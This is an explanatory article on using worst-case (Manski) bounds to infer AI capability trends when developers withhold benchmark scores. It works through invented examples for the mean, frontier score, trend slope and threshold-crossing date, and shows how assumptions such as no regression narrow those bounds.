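# Worst-case bounds on AI capability trends when developers disclose selectively

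## What is bounded when evaluation results are missing

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) models find out what a model can do by running it on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. They publish only some of the scores, often in a system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests and risk assessment. Partial identification is a method for drawing conclusions from incomplete data like this. It yields the set of values consistent with the data and with stated assumptions, rather than a single estimate. Econometricians call this the identified set. Charles Manski, an economist at Northwestern University, developed the method from the late 1980s onward, and first applied it to a survey in which researchers had lost track of some participants.

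Suppose a developer publishes a score of 62% for the model it releases in January and no score for the successor it releases in July. The July score could be anything from 0 to 100%, so an outsider trying to measure how fast capability is rising knows only that the change over six months lies between a fall of 62 points and a rise of 38. Most people would bet on a rise because they assume developers rarely replace a model with a worse one. That assumption may well be right, but it doesn't come from the published record, and it leaves the size of the rise unknown.

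### A score under a stated protocol

A score means little without its protocol: the instructions the model receives, the tools it may use, the number of attempts it gets and the rule for scoring them. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, give an example from CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark for finding and exploiting software flaws. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the flaws of one common type. A later project, Naptime, ran the same model with new scaffolding, the software around a model that gives it tools. The model then exploited 71% of those flaws on a single attempt and 100% over several.

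Two scores from different protocols do not make a trend, and a score under a new protocol does not fill a gap under the old one. The quantity to bound is therefore the score under a stated protocol. An upper bound on a missing score is not an upper bound on capability, because a test shows only observed behavior and the model's true capability may be higher. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) calls this limit of testing a commonplace of AI evaluation. A threshold is a score chosen in advance as important, for instance because a developer has promised stronger safeguards for any model that reaches it. A model can fall short of a threshold under one protocol and reach it under another.

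A withheld result is a score that a developer has not published, for whatever reason, but already has or could have produced under the stated protocol.

### Imprecision and identification

Published scores also have statistical imprecision, which more data reduces. If the January benchmark has 500 questions, the usual formula gives a 95% margin of about 4 points either side of 62%. With 5,000 questions, the margin is a little over 1 point.

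Testing the January model on more questions will not narrow the range for the July model. This is an identification problem, a limit that remains however much data of the same kind is collected. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, credits the economist Tjalling Koopmans with first formalising, in 1949, the distinction between such limits and the difficulties that come from having too few observations. Koopmans asked what a researcher could infer from complete knowledge of the distribution that generates the observations. Even with that knowledge, the problem of missing outcomes remains, because a larger sample adds new gaps along with new observations. If a developer releases twice as many models and still publishes scores for seven in ten, an outsider has twice as many scores but is no better informed about the other three in ten.

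### The missing-outcome bound

In an invented example, the public knows about ten models. Seven have published scores on a benchmark that runs from 0 to 100: 42, 48, 55, 58, 63, 66 and 74. The other three have no published scores. The quantity to bound is the share of all ten models that score at least 60.

Write m for the missing share, the fraction of the ten models that have no published score. Write a for the share of the scored models that reach 60, and b for the share of the unscored models that would reach it. The law of total probability splits S, the share of all ten that reach 60, into a published part and a missing part:

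S = (1 − m) · a + m · b

Readers can calculate m and a from the list of models and their published scores. Three of the ten models have no published score, so m, the missing share, is 3/10. Three of the seven published scores reach 60, so a is 3/7. The published record contains nothing about b, the share of the missing scores that reach 60, so b can be anything from 0 to 1. The share of all ten models that reach 60 is therefore between 0.30 (if b is 0) and 0.60 (if b is 1).

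These are the worst-case bounds, also called Manski bounds, which are the lowest and highest values obtained when missing results may take any possible value. The distance between them is m, the missing share. The published scores affect the position of the range but not its width. If all seven scores were 99, or all were 5, the range would still be 0.30 wide.

The same step works for an average, provided the scores have known limits. Manski (2003) shows in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions* that setting every missing outcome to its lowest possible value gives the lower bound, and setting every one to its highest gives the upper bound. The distance between the bounds is the missing share times the range of possible values. The seven published scores add up to 406, so the mean over all ten models is at least 40.6, if the three missing scores are all 0, and at most 70.6,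 if they are all 100.

Some measures of capability have no ceiling, such as the length of the longest task a model can finish. On such a scale, one missing value could be arbitrarily large, so the mean has no upper bound. The share of models that reach a given threshold can still be bounded in the worst case, because each missing model either reaches it or doesn't. Manski (1988) illustrated this with wages in *Anatomy of the Selection Problem*. If a small group of people moves to ever higher wages, the mean rises without limit, but the share of people earning less than any given wage changes by no more than that group's share of the population.

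A sharp bound cannot be narrowed without more data or assumptions. The range from 40.6 to 70.6 is sharp because, for every value inside it, some set of three missing scores would produce exactly that mean. (The share has only four possible values, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, because the three unscored models can add zero to three successes.) Not every valid range is sharp. In *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, Molinari (2020) uses the term "outer region" for a set that contains the sharp one and possibly other values, and notes that outer regions are often easier to compute and sometimes good enough. They arise easily when a calculation uses the same missing scores twice. An example in Manski's 2003 book is the interquartile range, the distance between the upper and lower quartiles. An analyst can bound each quartile separately and subtract, but the widest result then requires the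 same missing scores to be both very high, for the upper quartile, and very low, for the lower one, which is impossible.

### Missing at random, and what assumptions cost

Applied researchers usually make an assumption that replaces the range with a single estimate. The most common assumption is that results are missing at random, meaning that whether a result is missing is unrelated to its value. The three unscored models would then resemble the seven scored ones, so the estimated share is 3/7, or 0.43, and the estimated mean is 58.

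Manski classes the assumption that outcomes are missing at random as non-refutable, because it concerns only outcomes that nobody has observed. Published scores therefore cannot contradict it, and its credibility has to come from knowledge of why the other scores are missing. Perhaps the only setting in which researchers agree that it is highly credible, Manski writes, is an ideal randomized experiment with complete follow-up, where chance decides which outcomes go unobserved. Developers, by contrast, may see a score before deciding whether to publish it. They may withhold a poor result because it embarrasses them or a strong one because it would cause alarm, and they may skip a test because the answer seems obvious. In each case, whether a score is missing depends on what it is or what they expect it to be. Since these reasons can hide both low and high scores, an outsider cannot correct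 for them by simply adjusting the estimate up or down.

A survey in Manski's 1988 paper shows how much uncertainty can be hidden by assuming that missing results resemble the observed ones. Piliavin and Sosin interviewed homeless people in Minneapolis in December 1985 and looked for them again six months later. They found 64 of the 106 men, 21 of whom now had a home, and 14 of the 31 women, 3 of whom had a home. If the people they couldn't find resembled the others, 33% of the men and 21% of the women had left homelessness, and the men appear to have done better. Without that assumption, the worst-case bounds are 20% to 59% for the men and 10% to 65% for the women. The men's range lies inside the women's, so the survey cannot settle which group did better. Manski still considered both ranges informative, because he had imposed no restriction on who dropped out. Comparing this year's models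 with last year's has the same problem when both years have missing results.

Many possible assumptions about missing results are stronger than assuming nothing but weaker than assuming that the results are missing at random. Stronger assumptions allow more precise conclusions but make those conclusions less credible, a principle Manski calls the law of decreasing credibility. The law does not determine which assumptions to accept.

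Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, calculated how uncertain an election poll becomes without assumptions about the people who did not respond. The *New York Times* and Siena College interviewed 1,532 registered voters in the summer of 2024 after calling more than 113,000, a response rate of about 1.4%. Among respondents who named Donald Trump or Joe Biden, 54.4% chose Trump, with a conventional margin of sampling error of 2.5 points. That margin is based on the assumption that nonrespondents think like respondents. Dominitz and Manski replaced it with a total margin of error, which combines sampling error with the largest bias that nonresponse could cause, and centred the estimate on the middle of the possible range. With no assumption about the nonrespondents, the result is 50.1%, plus or minus 49.3 points. Even an unlimited number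 of respondents at the same response rate would not reduce the 49.3-point margin.

They then added assumptions about nonrespondents, without any new interviews. If between 30% and 70% of nonrespondents favour Trump, the total margin falls to 19.7 points. If nonrespondents' support for him is between 0 and 10 points lower than respondents', the total margin falls to 5.1 points, around an estimate of 49.5%. Under this last assumption, the poll looks almost as precise as it did in the newspaper's version, but Trump's clear lead becomes a near tie.

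Molinari's survey describes the procedure that follows from this. The analyst first finds the identified set from the data alone, then adds assumptions and reports how each one changes the set. This may produce a single value, but that is not the goal. Sensitivity analysis, a related approach, instead starts with a full model that yields one number, then relaxes the parts that look most doubtful.

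### Where the method came from

Economists and statisticians had derived bounds since the 1920s and 1930s, mostly for variables measured with error. The work relevant to missing results came out of a dispute about sex research. In 1950 the American Statistical Association's Commission on Statistical Standards appointed a committee to appraise the methods behind *Sexual Behavior in the Human Male*, by Alfred Kinsey and two colleagues. *Statistical Problems of the Kinsey Report* (Cochran, Mosteller and Tukey, 1953) contains the main text of the committee's findings. Manski recounts that, in work dated 1954, the same three statisticians proposed a conservative way to treat surveys with nonresponse, by computing the largest mean square error an estimate could have when nothing is known about why answers are missing. Their measure combined statistical imprecision with the identification problem,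 which is the uncertainty caused by the missing answers. Nobody followed up the proposal, and Cochran later thought the resulting values were too large to be useful.

Manski isolated the identification part in the December 1988 discussion paper, published the next year under the same title in the *Journal of Human Resources* (Manski 1989). He guessed at several reasons why so simple a bound had gone unnoticed. Econometricians were fixated on point estimates, and the conventional wisdom held that bounds were hard to estimate and rarely informative. Those who worked on selective data in the 1970s also mostly studied log wages, which have no obvious upper limit, so the bound on the mean is useless. In 1990 he applied the argument to medical and social treatments. The outcome a patient would have had under the other treatment is also missing, so for an outcome scaled from 0 to 1, the bound on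 a treatment's average result is as wide as the share of people who did not receive it. The term "partial identification" came into common use only in the early 2000s.

### From an average to a trend

Forecasts of AI capability usually concern the frontier score, the trend slope or the crossing date rather than the average model. The frontier score is the highest score reached by any model in a defined group up to a given date. The trend slope is the rate at which scores rise over time, and the crossing date is the first date on which the frontier score reaches a chosen threshold. A single withheld result can raise the frontier score, but in the example above it can shift the mean of ten models by at most 10 points.

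All of these depend on a list of models. Manski's derivation assumes that the researcher has such a list and knows, for everyone in the sample, whether the outcome is missing. A pollster knows this from the record of who did not answer. An outsider knows it for a model that a developer has announced without a score, and can count that model towards the missing share. But nobody outside the company can count the models that it has trained and never announced. If five such models existed alongside the ten, the share reaching 60 would lie between 3/15 and 11/15, or 0.20 and 0.73, instead of between 0.30 and 0.60. With no limit on their number, the missing share could be close to 1, and the bounds would cover almost the whole scale.

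An outsider can restore the count by restricting the group, for example to publicly released models. The bounds then hold only for those models, and an unreleased model may have reached the same score well before the group's crossing date.

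## Bounds that assume nothing about the missing scores

Missing scores affect some measures of a trend more than others. The same gaps can leave fairly tight bounds on the mean score of a group of models but no useful upper bound on the frontier score.

In an invented example, a developer releases eight models, one per quarter, and tests them on a benchmark scored from 0 to 1. It publishes five of the scores.

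| Quarter | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.10 | withheld | 0.22 | 0.30 | withheld | 0.45 | withheld | 0.62 |

The threshold is 0.60. No published study appears to compute such bounds for AI capability trends, so the figures below are illustrative and do not describe a real developer. They use the five published scores without adjustment, although a developer that reports only its best run would inflate its scores.

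Any list of eight scores is a possible history of this developer's models. A history is compatible with the public record if it keeps the five published scores and fills in the three missing ones with numbers from 0 to 1. An analyst can show that a bound is sharp by finding one compatible history that reaches it.

### The mean and the median

The five published scores add up to 1.69. If the three withheld scores are all 0, the mean of the eight is 1.69/8, or 0.211. If they are all 1, the mean is 4.69/8, or 0.586. These bounds differ by 3/8, the share of scores withheld. The published scores alone average 0.338.

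*AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong, 2026) derives the same bound from how people decide whether to respond. In its example of a company that asks customers for ratings, the mean is lowest if every customer with a rating above the minimum responds, so that those who don't respond would all have given the lowest rating.

The mean score across the eight models would be 0.211 if the developer withheld only complete failures and 0.586 if it withheld only perfect scores. Neither policy is very plausible, but either would produce the same public record.

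The median of eight scores is the average of the fourth and fifth smallest. If the three missing scores are all 0, the fourth is 0.10 and the fifth is 0.22, so the median is 0.16. If they are all 1, the fourth is 0.45 and the fifth is 0.62, so the median is 0.535.

This range is 0.375 wide, the same as the mean's, but only by coincidence. The width of the mean's range depends only on how many scores are missing, while the width of the median's depends on how far apart the published scores are. If all five published scores lay between 0.30 and 0.34, the median would lie there too, whatever the withheld scores were.

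The median has this advantage only while most scores are published. Molinari gives the general rule for a quantile, the score that a fraction α of the group does not exceed. Its upper bound is informative if the published share is at least α, and its lower bound is informative if the published share is more than 1 − α. For the median, α is 1/2, so both bounds are informative for this developer, which has published 5/8 of its scores. If it had withheld five scores instead of three, the median could be anything from 0 to 1.

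### The frontier score

After quarter 7, the frontier score is at least 0.62, because a published score reaches that level. It could be as high as 1, because any of the three withheld models might have a perfect score.

The quantile rule explains why the upper bound on the frontier score is so easily lost. An upper bound on the 90th percentile remains informative as long as no more than 10% of the scores are missing. The frontier score is the maximum, which is the limiting case as α approaches 1, so its upper bound is informative only if no scores are missing. Suppose a developer had released 100 models and published 99 scores. The missing score would widen the range for the mean by only 0.01, but it would put the upper bound on the frontier score at 1, or remove that bound entirely on a scale without a ceiling.

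The lower bound is much more reliable, because one published score is enough to establish it and no withheld score can reduce it. Published results can therefore show that the frontier has reached a given level, but only a complete list of scores can show that it hasn't.

Because the frontier score is cumulative, the score withheld in quarter 1 keeps the upper bound at 1 in every later quarter, even if the developer publishes everything it tests from then on. The range for the mean would narrow in that case, because the one missing score would make up a smaller share of all the scores.

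### The trend slope

Raising any single score never lowers the mean, the median or the frontier score. Setting every missing score to 0 therefore gives the lower bound for each of them, and setting every missing score to 1 gives the upper bound. This method doesn't work for the slope of a trend, because raising a score early in the period lowers the slope.

The least-squares slope is the slope of the straight line that comes closest to the scores, measured by the sum of squared errors. It can be written as a weighted sum. Write t for the quarter and y(t) for the score of the model released in it:

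slope = Σ w(t) · y(t), where w(t) = (t − mean t) / S

S is the sum of the squared deviations of the dates from their mean. Here the mean date is 3.5 and S is 42, so the weights run from −3.5/42 in quarter 0 to +3.5/42 in quarter 7. (The textbook formula also subtracts the mean score from each y(t), but that term drops out because the weights add up to zero.)

The published scores contribute 2.015/42 to the sum. The weights on the withheld scores are −2.5/42 in quarter 1, +0.5/42 in quarter 4 and +2.5/42 in quarter 6. To find the lowest slope, an analyst sets each missing score with a negative weight to 1 and each one with a positive weight to 0. Reversing these choices gives the highest slope:

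- lowest slope: (2.015 − 2.5) / 42 = −0.012 per quarter
- highest slope: (2.015 + 0.5 + 2.5) / 42 = 0.119 per quarter

*Set Identification of Generalized Linear Predictors* (Wüthrich, 2013) restates the general form of this rule, which covers regressions with several explanatory variables, and applies it to earnings that survey respondents misreport. Molinari's survey likewise shows that, with one explanatory variable, the slope is lowest when outcomes take their highest values up to the mean date and their lowest values after it. Neither bound requires capability to rise in a straight line, because the slope is that of the line that best fits a given history, even a curved or jagged one.

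A line fitted to only the five published scores rises by 0.075 per quarter. Using that slope for all eight models assumes that including the withheld scores would not change it. Without that assumption, the slope could be anywhere from slightly negative to more than 50% higher.

Even if the models in quarters 4 and 6 both scored 0, the trend is negative only if the model in quarter 1 scored more than 0.80. Most readers would reject a score that high between neighbours at 0.10 and 0.22, perhaps rightly, but rejecting it requires an assumption about how scores change from one model to the next.

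The width of the range depends on when the gaps occur as well as how many there are. The withheld score in quarter 4, close to the middle of the period, adds only 0.012 to the width. The withheld scores in quarters 1 and 6 add 0.060 each, and a missing score in quarter 0 or quarter 7 would add 0.083. If the developer released one more result, the score from quarter 1 or quarter 6 would narrow the range most.

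### The crossing date

The first published score of at least 0.60 is the 0.62 in quarter 7, so the crossing date is quarter 7 at the latest. It is earlier if a withheld score reached 0.60. Checking the gaps in order gives four cases:

- If the quarter 1 model scored at least 0.60, the crossing date is quarter 1.
- If it scored less and the quarter 4 model scored at least 0.60, the crossing date is quarter 4.
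- If both fell short and the quarter 6 model scored at least 0.60, the crossing date is quarter 6.
- If all three fell short, the crossing date is quarter 7.

The identified set for the crossing date is {1, 4, 6, 7}. The frontier score can rise only when a new model appears, so no date between two releases is possible. Quarters 0, 2, 3 and 5 are also impossible because the models released then have published scores below 0.60. The mean, the median and the slope change continuously as a missing score moves from 0 to 1, so they can take every value between their bounds, but the crossing date jumps from one release to another when a missing score passes 0.60. Meza (2026), in *Partial Identification under Imperfect Measurement*, notes that an identified set need not be an interval.

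Bounding the frontier score separately in each quarter can obscure this. In quarter 2, for example, the frontier score lies between 0.22 and 1. Plotting these ranges gives a band, and a line drawn inside the band could first reach 0.60 in any quarter from 1 to 7. Some of those lines match no possible history. A frontier score of 0.10 in quarter 1 and 0.70 in quarter 2 would stay inside the band, but the quarter 2 model scored 0.22, so it could not have raised the frontier to 0.70.

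Molinari describes the same problem in a more general setting. In her example, researchers observe two-thirds of all outcomes, spread evenly between 0 and 3. They bound the share of outcomes below each value separately, which again produces a band. She then constructs a distribution that stays inside the band but places only 1/9 of the population between 1 and 2, even though the observed outcomes alone place 2/9 there. Each bound is sharp for its own value, but the band as a whole is only an outer region. An interval from quarter 1 to quarter 7 is an outer region for the crossing date in the same sense. It is valid, but it includes quarters that three published scores rule out.

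If the threshold were 0.70, no published score would reach it and quarter 7 would drop out of the set. The possible answers would be quarter 1, quarter 4, quarter 6 and "not yet".

The date on which a fitted line reaches 0.60 is a different quantity from the crossing date and can't substitute for it. The line through the five published scores reaches 0.60 at 6.9 quarters, when the developer released nothing. That date may be useful as a summary of the trend, but missing scores affect it badly too. In the history where the slope is −0.012, the fitted line falls and never reaches 0.60, although a model had reached that threshold in quarter 1.

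### Which values can occur together

Each range above is sharp on its own, but an analyst cannot freely combine values from different ranges. Six histories, all with the same five published scores, show how the quantities vary together.

| Assumed scores in quarters 1, 4 and 6 | Mean | Median | Final frontier score | Slope | Crossing date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.211 | 0.160 | 0.62 | 0.048 | 7 |
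| 0.16, 0.38, 0.53 | 0.345 | 0.340 | 0.62 | 0.075 | 7 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.336 | 0.260 | 1 | 0.108 | 6 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.336 | 0.260 | 1 | −0.012 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0.461 | 0.375 | 1 | 0.119 | 4 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.586 | 0.535 | 1 | 0.060 | 1 |

No single set of values for the missing scores gives both the highest mean and the highest slope, so a worst case that combines them is impossible. The mean reaches its maximum of 0.586 only if the quarter 1 model has a perfect score, which lowers the slope to 0.060.

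The two histories with a single perfect score also have the same mean, median and final frontier score. In one, the trend is steep and the developer crosses the threshold in quarter 6. In the other, the trend is slightly negative and the developer crosses it in quarter 1. Even a precise estimate of the average would not distinguish them, because an average does not depend on the order of the scores.

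Knowing one quantity can also narrow the bounds on another. If an outsider learned that the developer first crossed the threshold in quarter 7, all three withheld scores would have to be below 0.60. The mean would then be below 0.436, and the slope would lie between 0.012 and 0.091, which would rule out a falling trend even if the developer released none of the withheld scores.

### When nobody can count the models

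So far the group has been the developer's released models. If the group is all the developer's existing models, including any it never announced, eight is only a minimum.

If outsiders don't know how many models the developer has, they don't know the denominator of the mean. If the developer has k models that outsiders don't know about, the mean is at least 1.69/(8 + k) and at most (4.69 + k)/(8 + k).

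| Unannounced models | Range for the mean | Range for the median | Range for the highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.211 to 0.586 | 0.16 to 0.535 | 0.62 to 1 |
| 1 | 0.188 to 0.632 | 0.10 to 0.62 | 0.62 to 1 |
| 3 | 0.154 to 0.699 | 0 to 1 | 0.62 to 1 |
| 32 | 0.042 to 0.917 | 0 to 1 | 0.62 to 1 |

The range for the mean widens gradually, but three unannounced models are enough to make the median uninformative, because more than half the scores are then missing. The range for the highest score doesn't change, since the three withheld scores had already removed its upper bound.

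One way to recover a bound on the mean is to assume a minimum published share. Wüthrich does this for a related problem, in which an unknown fraction of survey answers is wrong. Researchers assume a minimum share of accurate answers and put it into the formula, which gives bounds that also hold for any larger share. In the example, someone who believes that at least a quarter of the developer's models have published scores can place the mean between about 0.08 and 0.83. These bounds are wide, and they depend on a belief about how many models the developer keeps to itself. A limit on the number of unannounced models does not tighten the bounds on the highest score unless the limit is zero.

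Suppose the developer fills all three gaps, and the scores are 0.16, 0.38 and 0.53. No scores are now missing for released models, so their mean is 0.345, the frontier score is 0.62, the slope is 0.075 and the crossing date is quarter 7. But if even one unannounced model exists, the upper bound on the frontier score among all existing models is 1 again.

It would also turn the list of possible crossing dates into an interval. The set {1, 4, 6, 7} contains only release dates because a released model enters the record on its release date. A developer can finish an unannounced model on any day between two releases, so the crossing could have happened at any time up to quarter 7. The released models also existed before their release, so even the model that scored 0.62 could have reached the threshold weeks or months before quarter 7.

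Released models are a subset of all models, so the first crossing of the threshold among all models comes no later than the first among released ones. A released model's published score above the threshold therefore sets a latest possible crossing date for both groups. If every released model has a published score and all the scores are below the threshold, no released model has crossed it, but an unreleased one may have.

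The right group of models depends on the question. An estimate of what customers could have done with the developer's products in quarter 5 should cover only the released models, since customers couldn't use the others. The developer's own staff may have been able to use unreleased models too, so an estimate of what they could do that quarter should cover every model in existence, and the public scores give no upper limit for that group.

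Unannounced models affect the slope most because their dates are missing along with their scores. Molinari reports that Joel Horowitz and Manski studied prediction when explanatory variables may be missing as well as outcomes, and found the problem considerably worse than with missing outcomes alone. In the example, suppose the developer had trained a large number of unannounced models, half in quarter 3 with scores of 0 and half in quarter 4 with scores of 1. The fitted slope would be close to 1 per quarter, a rise across the entire scale in three months. Swapping the scores would bring the slope close to −1. With eight known release dates, the slope could be no higher than 0.119.

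### Adding a confidence interval

The bounds so far treat each published score as exact. An interval that allows for statistical imprecision has to extend beyond the identified set at each end.

If the benchmark has 500 questions and the errors in the five published scores are independent, the lower bound on the mean, 0.211, has a standard error of about 0.005. The upper bound has the same standard error because it equals the lower bound plus a constant. In reality, all the models answer the same questions, so their errors would tend to move together.

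Molinari distinguishes confidence intervals that cover the entire identified set with a chosen probability from those that cover the true value with that probability. To cover the whole set 95% of the time, the interval for the mean must extend 1.96 standard errors past each end, from 0.201 to 0.597. To cover only the true mean 95% of the time, 1.645 standard errors are enough, which gives 0.202 to 0.595. The smaller extension works because the true mean can't be at both ends of the range at once. If it lies at the lower end, the interval misses it only when the estimate of that end is too high.

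The difference is tiny here because missing scores account for nearly all of the width. They contribute 0.375, and sampling error adds about 0.02.

More complicated bounds rarely have a simple formula for their standard error, so researchers usually estimate it by simulation. A bootstrap redraws the data many times, with replacement, and recalculates the bounds each time. Franguridi (2026), in slides on worst-case bounds for regressions with incomplete data, builds confidence regions with a version of the bootstrap that Fang and Santos published in 2019. Chen and colleagues warn that the standard bootstrap can fail when a bound comes from an optimization problem and small changes in the data can change which solution is best. They instead use subsampling, which recalculates the bounds on many smaller samples, and construct confidence regions both for the individual endpoints and for the whole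 set.

A frontier score can raise a similar difficulty when two leading models have nearly equal scores, because the model in first place may change from one redraw to the next. In the example, the leader is 0.17 ahead of the next published score, so the lower limit can be calculated from the leader's sampling error alone, which is about 0.022 with 500 questions. The one-sided 95% lower limit for the final frontier score is 0.584, and the upper limit stays at 1 because no score can be higher.

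The lower limit is now below the threshold of 0.60. If the threshold refers to performance on questions of this type in general, rather than on these particular 500, the score of 0.62 no longer proves that the quarter 7 model reached it. The crossing could then fall in quarter 1, 4, 6 or 7, or later. With 5,000 questions, the lower limit would rise to 0.609, which would rule out a crossing after quarter 7. Quarters 1, 4 and 6 would remain possible however many questions the benchmark contained.

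## Narrowing the bounds without assuming a motive for withholding

An assumption about how capability changes over time can rule out a crossing in quarter 1, 4 or 6, which more benchmark questions cannot do. An outsider can make such an assumption without knowing why the developer withheld a score, and can partly check it against the published scores.

### No regression

Under the no-regression assumption, a later model in a defined series scores at least as high as an earlier one. Each withheld score then lies between the nearest published scores before and after it. For the eight quarterly models, this gives:

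- quarter 1: between 0.10 and 0.22
- quarter 4: between 0.30 and 0.45
- quarter 6: between 0.45 and 0.62

The slope is lowest when the missing early score is as high as possible and the two later ones are as low as possible:

- lowest slope: (2.015 − 2.5 × 0.22 + 0.5 × 0.30 + 2.5 × 0.45) / 42 = 0.065 per quarter
- highest slope: (2.015 − 2.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.45 + 2.5 × 0.62) / 42 = 0.084 per quarter

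Without the assumption, the slope could be anywhere from −0.012 to 0.119. The assumption narrows that range to about one-seventh of its width. Quarters 1 and 4 are no longer possible crossing dates, because the models released then scored at most 0.22 and 0.45, below the threshold of 0.60. Quarter 6 remains possible, but only if the model released then scored in the top 0.02 of its range. The identified set for the crossing date is therefore {6, 7}.

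Much of this depends on the 0.62 in quarter 7. If the developer withholds that score too, the ranges for quarters 1 and 4 do not change, but the models in quarters 6 and 7 could have any score from 0.45 up. The final frontier score then lies between 0.45 and 1, the slope lies between 0.051 and 0.139, and the crossing date is quarter 6, quarter 7 or "not yet". The no-regression assumption lowers the upper bound on a missing score only if the developer later publishes another one. It therefore cannot lower the upper bound on current capability when the latest scores are withheld, and current capability is usually what a forecaster most wants to know.

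The assumption of no regression can fail for ordinary reasons. Developers release small, cheap models after large ones. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests may lower its score on a test of dangerous knowledge, and training that makes it better at programming may make it worse at something else. An analyst can make the assumption more credible by defining the series narrowly, for example as the largest model in each generation from one developer. But a narrower series has fewer published scores, so the ranges between them are wider.

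Estimates from METR, a research organisation, show why the choice of series matters. METR estimates how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. Its estimate was 121 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and 101 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, released about a month later. If the o3 estimate had been missing, an analyst who assumed no regression across both companies would have placed o3 at 101 minutes or less. The two confidence intervals overlap, so measurement error may explain the apparent fall, and the comparison does not refute the assumption. Because the models come from different developers, the comparison also cannot test the assumption for a single developer's models. The frontier score across both companies is unaffected, because it stays at 121 minutes when a weaker model appears.

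Published scores can contradict the assumption of no regression, which is an advantage over the assumption that results are missing at random. A single drop in published scores would be enough, if it were too large for sampling error to explain. The absence of a drop is weaker evidence, because a developer that withheld every score lower than an earlier one would never publish a drop, however often its models got worse.

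### How badly the assumption can fail

Few people would insist that no model ever scores lower than its predecessor, so it is more useful to ask how large a drop would change the conclusion. A conclusion's breakdown point is the smallest violation of an assumption at which the conclusion no longer follows.

An analyst can relax the assumption of no regression by allowing any later model to score up to r below an earlier one, where r = 0 means no regression. For the developer to have crossed the threshold before quarter 6, the model in quarter 1 or quarter 4 must have reached 0.60. If the quarter 4 model did, the next model, with its published score of 0.45, was at least 0.15 worse. If the quarter 1 model did, scores fell by at least 0.38, to the published 0.22 in quarter 2. The conclusion that the developer did not cross the threshold before quarter 6 therefore holds for any r below 0.15.

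| Conclusion | Breakdown point |
|---|---|
| No crossing before quarter 6 | 0.15 |
| No crossing before quarter 4 | 0.38 |
| The fitted trend is rising | 0.81 |
| A crossing by quarter 7 | none |

For the fitted trend not to rise, the score would have to fall by at least about 0.81, from 0.81 in quarter 1 to 0 in quarters 4 and 6. The last conclusion in the table has no breakdown point because it follows from the published 0.62 alone.

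Sampling error could not plausibly produce a fall of 0.15. On a benchmark with 500 questions, the difference between two scores near the middle of the scale has a standard error of about 0.03, if the errors are independent. A fall of 0.15 is almost five times that, so it would have to be a real loss of performance, such as might occur if the quarter 5 model were much smaller. A reader who knows that the quarter 4 and quarter 5 models had similar sizes and purposes has good reason to accept the conclusion without believing that regressions never happen.

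### A cap on growth

A growth cap, which is an assumed maximum rate at which the score can rise, limits a missing score from both sides. With a cap of 0.12 per quarter, the quarter 6 model scored at most 0.57, because the quarter 5 model scored 0.45. It also scored at least 0.50, because the quarter 7 model scored 0.62. By the same reasoning, the quarter 1 score lies between 0.10 and 0.22 and the quarter 4 score between 0.33 and 0.42.

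All three scores are below 0.60, so the crossing date is quarter 7. This result does not depend on the no-regression assumption. At a cap of 0.15, the quarter 6 model could have scored exactly 0.60, so quarter 6 returns to the set. The breakdown point equals the one for regressions because both are the distance from the quarter 5 score to the threshold.

| Assumption | Mean | Slope | Final frontier score | Crossing date |
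|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.211 to 0.586 | −0.012 to 0.119 | 0.62 to 1 | 1, 4, 6 or 7 |
| Growth cap of 0.20 | 0.298 to 0.393 | 0.058 to 0.091 | 0.62 to 0.65 | 6 or 7 |
| No regression | 0.318 to 0.373 | 0.065 to 0.084 | 0.62 | 6 or 7 |
| Growth cap of 0.12 | 0.328 to 0.363 | 0.069 to 0.081 | 0.62 | 7 |

Even a loose cap of 0.20 removes most of the width between the bounds, because every gap in this record is only one quarter long. Longer gaps allow more growth, so the same cap would narrow the bounds much less for a developer that published one score a year.

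A cap on quarterly gains gives an upper bound on the current score, which the no-regression assumption does not. If the developer withholds the score of 0.62, a cap of 0.12 allows at most 0.57 in quarter 6 and 0.69 in quarter 7, so the final frontier score lies between 0.45 and 0.69. The upper bound rises by another 0.12 with each quarter that passes without a published score. Five quarters after the last published score, it reaches 1 and the cap no longer narrows the bounds.

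The published scores rule out any cap below 0.085, since the score rose by 0.17 in the two quarters from 5 to 7. They cannot show that 0.12 is high enough, because the whole rise may have come in one quarter. A new training method could cause a jump like that. Scores on many tests also rise slowly at first, quickly in the middle of the scale and slowly again near the top, so a cap based on the slow early period would be too low just as the score approached the threshold.

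### Scores on other benchmarks

A developer that withholds a model's score on one benchmark usually publishes its scores on others. Smola (2026), in *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, studied how well a model's scores on some benchmarks predict its scores on the rest. Two underlying factors account for 90% of the variance in 5,452 models' scores on the 57 subjects of MMLU, a test of general knowledge. In a more varied set of scores, from 118 models on 114 benchmarks, it takes eight factors to account for 90% of the variance.

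With a single published benchmark, an analyst calculates how many standard deviations above or below the average the model scored, then multiplies by the correlation between that benchmark and the missing one. The result is the model's predicted distance from the average on the missing benchmark, in standard deviations. With several published benchmarks, the analyst uses a linear regression to predict the missing score.

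Suppose this method predicts a score of 0.53 for the quarter 6 model. The model still fell short of 0.60 if that prediction is too low by less than 0.07. Suppose the correlation is 0.9 and scores on the missing benchmark have a standard deviation of 0.15 across models. The correlation leaves 19% of the variance unexplained (1 − 0.9²), so a typical prediction error is 0.15 × √0.19, or about 0.065. If errors followed a normal distribution, the true score would reach 0.60 about one time in seven, so even a correlation this high does not settle whether the model crossed the threshold.

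Researchers also have to estimate the correlation between two benchmarks from models with published scores on both. One of Smola's tables, drawn from papers and model cards (the short documents that developers publish about their models), covers 83 models and 49 benchmarks and is about one-third full. Too few of those models have scores on the same benchmarks for Smola to estimate the correlations well. Developers' selective reporting therefore weakens the method outsiders would use to estimate the missing scores.

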